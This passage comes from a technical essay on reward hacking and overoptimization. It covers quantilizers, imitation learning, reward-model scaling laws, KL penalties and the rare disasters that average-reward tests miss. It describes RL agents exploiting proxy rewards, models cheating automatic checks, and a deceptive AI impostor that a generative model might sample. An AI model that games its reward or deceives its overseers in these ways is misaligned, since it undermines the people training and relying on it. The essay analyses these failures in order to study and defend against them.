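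Cohen and Hutter, two of the same researchers, later defended imitation without optimization in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), which replies to six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would cause extinction. One argument, which they attribute to Krueger, is that "achieve X optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator will learn to optimize instead. They answer that an imitator has to explain all of its data, and that a model which copies people in most situations but optimizes in a few special ones is "curiously cumbersome". They add that no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense of taking over the world to be sure of success.

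The programs in the proof of Theorem 1 are cumbersome in this way, since they copy people until the event and optimize afterwards. The two claims are compatible because a cumbersome program needs Δ extra bits. If Δ is 100, the theorem guarantees the optimizing programs only about 10^-30 of the weight, so they pose little risk to someone who only samples from the imitator. But an optimizer with a KL budget of 69 nats can follow them every time. The argument that pure imitation is safe therefore doesn't apply to a system that selects strongly among imitations.

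### Impostors in a generative model

Some dangerous plans may be short because the model already knows how to carry them out. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn imagines prompting a language model to write as a good and extremely capable person with a given task, sampling many answers and keeping the best. The prompt alone may not be enough, since it also fits a person who only thinks they are good. As q shrinks, the selected answers come from less likely authors. Jermyn's worst case is a deceptive AI pretending to be a well-meaning biologist.

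Choosing this author might take few bits, because the model's knowledge supplies the rest of the plan. Suppose the model writes as such an impostor once in 10,000 answers (13.3 bits), and the impostor's answers always score near the top. A quantilizer would then draw one answer in 100 from the impostor at q = 0.01, and every answer at q = 0.0001.

Jermyn also argues that quantilizing gains power only by giving up safety, because an ordinary good person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve open problems in quantum chemistry. If both are rare, selecting strongly enough to get a solution may also produce a takeover. This conclusion doesn't follow if the base distribution produces successes far more often than disasters. Impostors are the more serious problem, because a model may produce them about as often as brilliant answers.

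Jermyn also doubts that repeated sampling is an efficient use of compute. Drawing 100 samples gains 6.6 bits of selection and drawing a million gains only 20, so training a larger model for longer may produce the same ability with less compute. A commenter replied that developers could avoid the repeated sampling by training a second model on the selected answers. The same commenter thought the trade-off between selection and safety mattered less than the chance that the training distribution was already unsafe.

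Another commenter suggested feeding the model's outputs back into its training, so that its version of a fairly good biologist slowly improves. Density ratios multiply across these rounds. If each round keeps the top tenth and the model learns the result exactly, three rounds can raise the probability of an action 1,000-fold, the same increase that a single round with q = 0.001 can produce. Jermyn wasn't reassured either, and thought there could be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model.

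### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is a base distribution that underestimates on purpose. It comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, who designed an imitator that hands the decision to a person when its candidate models disagree. At each step, the imitator does three things:

1. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current weight, and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
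2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. It uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one kept model predicts that the trader sells 60% of the time and buys 40%, and another predicts 50% for each. The imitator then sells with probability 50%, buys with probability 40%, and asks with the remaining 10%.

The guarantee requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidate models. If its starting weight is w and α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model is always kept. The imitator's probability for each action is then never higher than the demonstrator's. Cohen and colleagues use this to make the KL limit apply to the demonstrator as well. Lowering the base probabilities can only raise a policy's KL divergence from the base, so any policy within b nats of the cautious base is also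 within b nats of the demonstrator.

The same inequality also fixes the quantilizer, because it makes the ratio M at most 1. A system that takes each action at most 1/q times as often as the cautious base therefore also takes it at most 1/q times as often as people do. In the trading example, the false crash rate falls from 0.001 to zero for every q. But the remaining actions may not have enough probability to fill the quantile, and then the system has to ask for help.

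The proven limit on how often it asks is extremely weak. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show that if θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³

This sum is finite, so asking becomes rarer over time, but the total number of questions may still be infinite. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the upper bound on the sum is about 4.8 × 10^15, which guarantees an average asking rate below 10% only after about 5 × 10^18 decisions.

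Results were far better in a toy example, where an imitator with about half a million candidate models learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. The clients would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, about three eighths of which involved a client request, the imitator asked for help around 487 times on average, or on roughly 4% of client requests. No client left in any of 20 runs. If the models had equal starting weights, the formula's limit for this case is about 2 × 10^50, which is too high to give almost any information about how often the imitator actually needs help. The example is also very easy, because every candidate model has the same simple structure and one of them is exactly right.

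Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the design, argued about harder cases. One case has N decisions and N models, only one of which is correct. On one unknown decision, all the wrong models agree on a catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model disagrees with the rest. A lone dissenter might be the correct model or a wrong one, so the imitator has to ask every time. The number of questions then grows like 1/w, and the commenter thought w could be smaller than 2^(−10^14).

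One of the designers replied that this arrangement was implausible because most wrong models would make mistakes on the earliest observations. Each early answer should therefore eliminate a large share of them, and the number of questions needed would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. After that, it would depend on the weight of the treacherous models relative to the correct one.

Another commenter sketched a rule that needs fewer questions, for a deterministic demonstrator with two possible actions. It assumes that the treacherous models have a combined weight of at most m. The system asks only when the surviving models disagree and the weights behind the two actions differ by at most m. Each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight until little more than m is left. After that, each question eliminates at least one model. The total is roughly log(1/m) + m/w questions,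 which is small if m is ten times w. But one participant gave a significant probability to m/w being 2^100 or more, which would make the rule useless.

Nobody knows how to build the cautious base for a modern language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of kept candidates, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. If all the models share a mistake, they won't disagree about it, so the system won't ask for help. The system would also need the most human answers at the worst time. For example, if a firm ran thousands of such traders, an unprecedented market event could make all of them stop and ask at once.

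## Measured harm compared with the bounds

In each column below, one in a million decisions drawn from the base distribution crashes the market. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might crash it once in ten thousand decisions, once in a million or once in a hundred million, depending on where the crashes fall in the ranking by profit. The 1/q limit allows all three rates.

| q | Crashes unrelated to profit | Crashes spread evenly over the top 1% | Crashes rarer among profitable trades | Limit p/q |
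|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 10^-6 |
| 0.1 | 10^-6 | 10^-5 | 10^-7 | 10^-5 |
| 0.01 | 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 10^-8 | 10^-4 |
| 0.001 | 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 10^-9 | 10^-3 |
| 10^-4 | 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 10^-10 | 10^-2 |

If crashes are unrelated to profit, selection doesn't change the crash probability. If they all occur in the most profitable 1% of trades, the first two tenfold cuts in q remove only harmless trades, so the crash probability equals the limit. Further cuts remove crashes and harmless trades in equal proportion, so the probability stays at one in ten thousand. In the falling case, the crash rate falls linearly from two in a million for the least profitable trade to zero for the most profitable, so the top q fraction has an average rate of pq.

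To tell these cases apart, the designers need to know the crash rate at each level of profit. They need about three million draws from the base distribution to establish with 95% confidence that the rate in the top 1% is below one in ten thousand. They need about 300 million draws to distinguish the flat case from the falling one at q = 0.01.

Even a perfect measurement at q = 0.01 doesn't determine the crash probability at a smaller q. If the crashes filled the top-scoring millionth of the base distribution, the probability at q = 0.01 would again be one in ten thousand. At q = 10^-4 it would be 1%, a hundred times higher than if the crashes were spread evenly over the top 1%.

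Harm can also fall at first and then rise, because mild selection removes clumsy actions while strong selection finds actions that exploit the score. Experiments with language models often show this pattern, but the main experiments with quantilizers show it less clearly.

### Quantilizers in three games

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers in modified versions of three standard reinforcement learning environments. Each environment gave the system a proxy utility that differed from the performance the designer wanted.

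| Environment | Demonstrations | Proxy utility | True performance | Demonstrations in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the goal quickly | 9 |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far a hopping robot leans forward | Duration plus distance travelled | 38 |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 4 |

Carey built each quantilizer by training a neural network to copy the best-scoring fraction q of the human demonstrations. The plotted results use q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each, although the paper's methods section gives 0.125 as the smallest value. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy.

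The reinforcement learning agents all exploited the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers had higher true performance than these agents in all three environments.

Imitation was harder to beat than the reinforcement learning baselines. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but larger values of q gave little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore true only of the reinforcement learning baselines.

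The quantilizer theorem requires that the omitted part of the reward never be positive. Only Video Pinball met this condition, so the theory gave the most reason to expect good results there. One reason the results didn't match is that the theorem limits the worst case and doesn't guarantee better average performance than imitation. Another is that the trained networks only approximated quantilizers. In Video Pinball, the game score showed no clear trend as q fell, so lowering q may not have produced stronger optimization. At q = 0.01, the network had only about four games to learn from.

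The Hopper controller, which produced the best result in the experiments, departed from the theory in a different way. The players could push each joint forwards, backwards or not at all, but the controller used the average of the movements that its networks predicted. If a network predicted a forward push with 60% probability and no push with 40%, the robot made a push of 0.6, which no player could have made. The density ratio of such an action is infinite, so the theorem's 1/q limit doesn't apply to this controller.

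### The overoptimization curve

The best-known measurements of this kind in language models come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward, a stand-in for what people want. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of those labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

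As optimization increased, the gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let the gold reward have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the starting model. The fitted curves for the average gold reward were

best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy model and its training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Once either curve falls below zero, the optimized model is worse than the initial model.

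Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence. It then accurately predicted new results for n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. But the formula can't hold indefinitely if the gold reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, because the √KL bound limits the fall in average gold reward to 1.41√KL, while the fitted curve eventually falls in proportion to KL.

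Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and that the two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores. They concluded that researchers shouldn't use KL divergence to compare the strength of different optimization methods. Model size mattered less than they expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

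Gao et al. also varied the KL penalty. The gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence, so adding a penalty affected it in the same way as stopping training earlier. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold reward. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods like DPO. The study used GPT-4's preferences between responses in place of the gold reward.

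### Why the true reward falls

Independent Gaussian error in the proxy can't explain the decline in gold reward, because such error only slows the rise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy would reward length even where it no longer helps.

Mroueh derives a limit with a similar shape. Let e be the amount by which the proxy overstates the gold reward of a response, minus its average under the base distribution. A policy's gain in gold reward is its gain in proxy reward minus its average e. For a Boltzmann policy,

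E_π[e] ≥ (1/β) ln E_*[exp(βe)]

where E_* is the average under the Boltzmann policy that uses the gold reward with the same β. As β rises from zero to infinity, the right side moves from the average of e under the gold-based policy towards its maximum. The worst overestimates therefore matter more and more.

Mroueh then assumes that the right side is at least δ times the gold-based policy's KL divergence from the base. If both policies have the same divergence K, the gain in gold reward is at most

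σ√(2K) − δK

With σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, this limit peaks at 1 when K is 2 nats and returns to zero at 8 nats. It has the same form as the fitted best-of-n curve, although Mroueh derives it for the Boltzmann policy. The decline follows from the assumption, because an error proportional to K eventually exceeds a gain proportional to √K. The result explains the fitted curve only if overestimation actually grows in proportion to K.

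Mroueh's result for best-of-n assumes that the proxy's error is at most ε on every response. The true gain can then fall short of the proxy gain by at most 2ε, for any n. A large decline therefore requires large errors on some responses, even if the average error is small.

Aminian and colleagues derive a limit on the regret of soft best-of-n, which is how far its average true reward falls short of the best possible. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a very large n, the limit is

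√ε_β × (√C₁ + √C₂) + ln(C₂)/β

C₁ is one divided by the base probability of the response with the highest proxy reward, and C₂ is the same quantity for the true reward. ε_β is a β-dependent measure of squared reward error. The first term rises with β and the second falls, so an intermediate β gives the lowest limit.

This bound can be very pessimistic. Suppose a tenth of all responses are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, and the proxy misjudges only one response in 100,000, scoring it 1 when it is worth 0. The bound on regret reaches its minimum of 0.55 at β ≈ 6 and is vacuous by β = 10. The actual regret is 0.022 at β = 6 and 0.0005 at β = 10. A designer who chose β by minimizing the bound would lose more than 40 times as much reward as one who chose β = 10.

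In this example the bound is loose because the error is spread harmlessly among many good responses. In other cases, no method can do well. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that any method of choosing responses can fall short of a comparison policy by at least

¼ × √(coverage of the comparison policy) × root-mean-square reward error

for some true reward consistent with the error. With a coverage of 100 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, this shortfall is 0.25. Better selection can't remove it, because the system doesn't have the information it would need.

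They also prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical value. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Their alternative uses a chi-squared penalty when choosing among the draws, and its accuracy didn't decline as n grew. Aminian and colleagues also found, using prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, that performance with a weak reward model fell at large n and that choosing less greedily among the draws reduced the decline.

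### Finding the peak

A theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states that any bounded, non-negative true reward must follow one of four patterns as optimization grows under best-of-n and similar methods. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper uses the term "hacking threshold" for the setting at which the true reward starts to fall.

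That claim is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 0 for responses in the bottom half by proxy score, 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 0 between the 90th and 99.9th, and 1 above that. The average true reward of best-of-n rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, and rises above 0.99 by n = 5,000. A developer who finds one peak therefore can't be sure it is the only turning point. For best-of-n, the claim holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

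Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws one response plus a random number of extra responses, averaging μ, and keeps the highest-scoring one. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of a Boltzmann policy's at the same average score. Because the average number of draws is μ + 1, developers know in advance that the method's expected hidden harm is at most μ + 1 times the base policy's.

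Their tuning method, HedgeTune, searches for the hacking threshold, but it needs the true rewards of a sample of responses. How far developers can optimize also depends on how much data they trained the proxy on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this effect with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts.

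The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels matched the gold scores. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Results were similar with Boltzmann reweighting and with training on noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the originals.

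Their theoretical model treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent Gaussians. If a fraction f of all possible responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2fM)})

The corresponding advice is to set the KL budget to about ln(fM). With 300,000 comparisons, this is 8.0 nats if f = 0.01 and 12.6 nats if f = 1. A budget of 8.0 nats allows the probability of a one-in-a-million crash to rise to about 63%, and 12.6 nats allows it to rise to about 93%. So a budget that suits the average reward can provide almost no protection against a rare disaster.

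Training can quickly pass the point where the true reward peaks. In one experiment in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward to about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the training data, and reached zero after two. Restricting the updates to a few trusted directions kept the true reward above 0.51.

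### Training with no KL penalty

Standard descriptions of RLHF still include a KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as typical. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it the most common way to keep a learned reward accurate during training, but adds that it limits how much the model can learn. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) treats the penalty as optional, and the training objective in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) allows a KL coefficient of zero.

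The penalty seems to be less common for models trained to reason, judging by the trend that *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* describes. That trend doesn't show what any particular company does, and a model described as "trained with reinforcement learning" may or may not have been trained with a penalty.

A coefficient of zero corresponds to an infinite β, so the penalty provides no guarantee. Training usually stops before it reaches the exact optimum, so developers can still measure the final KL divergence and calculate how much harm the bound allows at that value. But they learn the divergence only after training, and nothing in the objective keeps it low.

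In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If a run reached 0.1 nats after 100 steps and KL kept growing this way, it would reach 10 nats after 1,000 steps, and the limit on the crash probability would rise from 1.2% to 76%. Their training algorithm limited how far each update could move the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows the drift but doesn't limit the total distance from the base policy.

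Developers have reasons besides speed to drop the penalty. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which an automatic check accepts both correct answers and answers that cheat it. In one setting, training without a penalty made cheating less common among accepted answers. Raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 (β ≈ 3.3) cancelled this improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A penalty preserves the base model's faults along with its good behaviour, so it helps only if the base model is better than what training would produce without the penalty.

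A weak penalty can have the opposite problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the effect of proxy errors grows exponentially as the penalty coefficient falls. Neither result gives a coefficient that works everywhere, because both effects depend on the base and on where the proxy is wrong.

### Rare disasters and measured averages

An error that affects many responses shows up in a test of average reward. If a proxy favours long answers, a few hundred samples may reveal that the optimized model writes too much. A disastrous response that occurs once in a million samples is much harder to detect, even in a large experiment.

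Aouad and colleagues' test set contained 1,048,576 responses, 8,192 for each of 128 prompts. If one response in a million were disastrous, the set would have a 35% chance of containing none. In that case, raising β could never reveal the disaster, because their Boltzmann policies only reweight responses in the set. Even if the set contained one disastrous response and the proxy scored it highest for its prompt, best-of-8,192 would choose it for only that one prompt out of 128. If its gold score were five standard deviations below average, it would lower the measured average by only about 0.04 standard deviations.

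The gold model might also fail to give the disaster a low score. Gao and colleagues list this kind of mismatch between their gold reward and what people want as the main limitation of their study. They also did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that are.

Choosing n by the average true reward can therefore be dangerous. Suppose the true reward rises evenly from 0 to 1 with the proxy score, except that the top-scoring millionth of responses each cause a loss of 10,000. A developer who samples 100,000 responses has a 90% chance of seeing none of the disastrous ones. The true reward then appears to rise with n without reaching a hacking threshold, so the developer might choose n = 8,192. The apparent average is 0.9999, but the probability of disaster is 0.8% and the expected loss is about 82. The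 best choice is n = 9, which gives an average of 0.81 after subtracting the expected loss, but the developer would need to know about the disastrous responses to find it, and the sample probably missed them.
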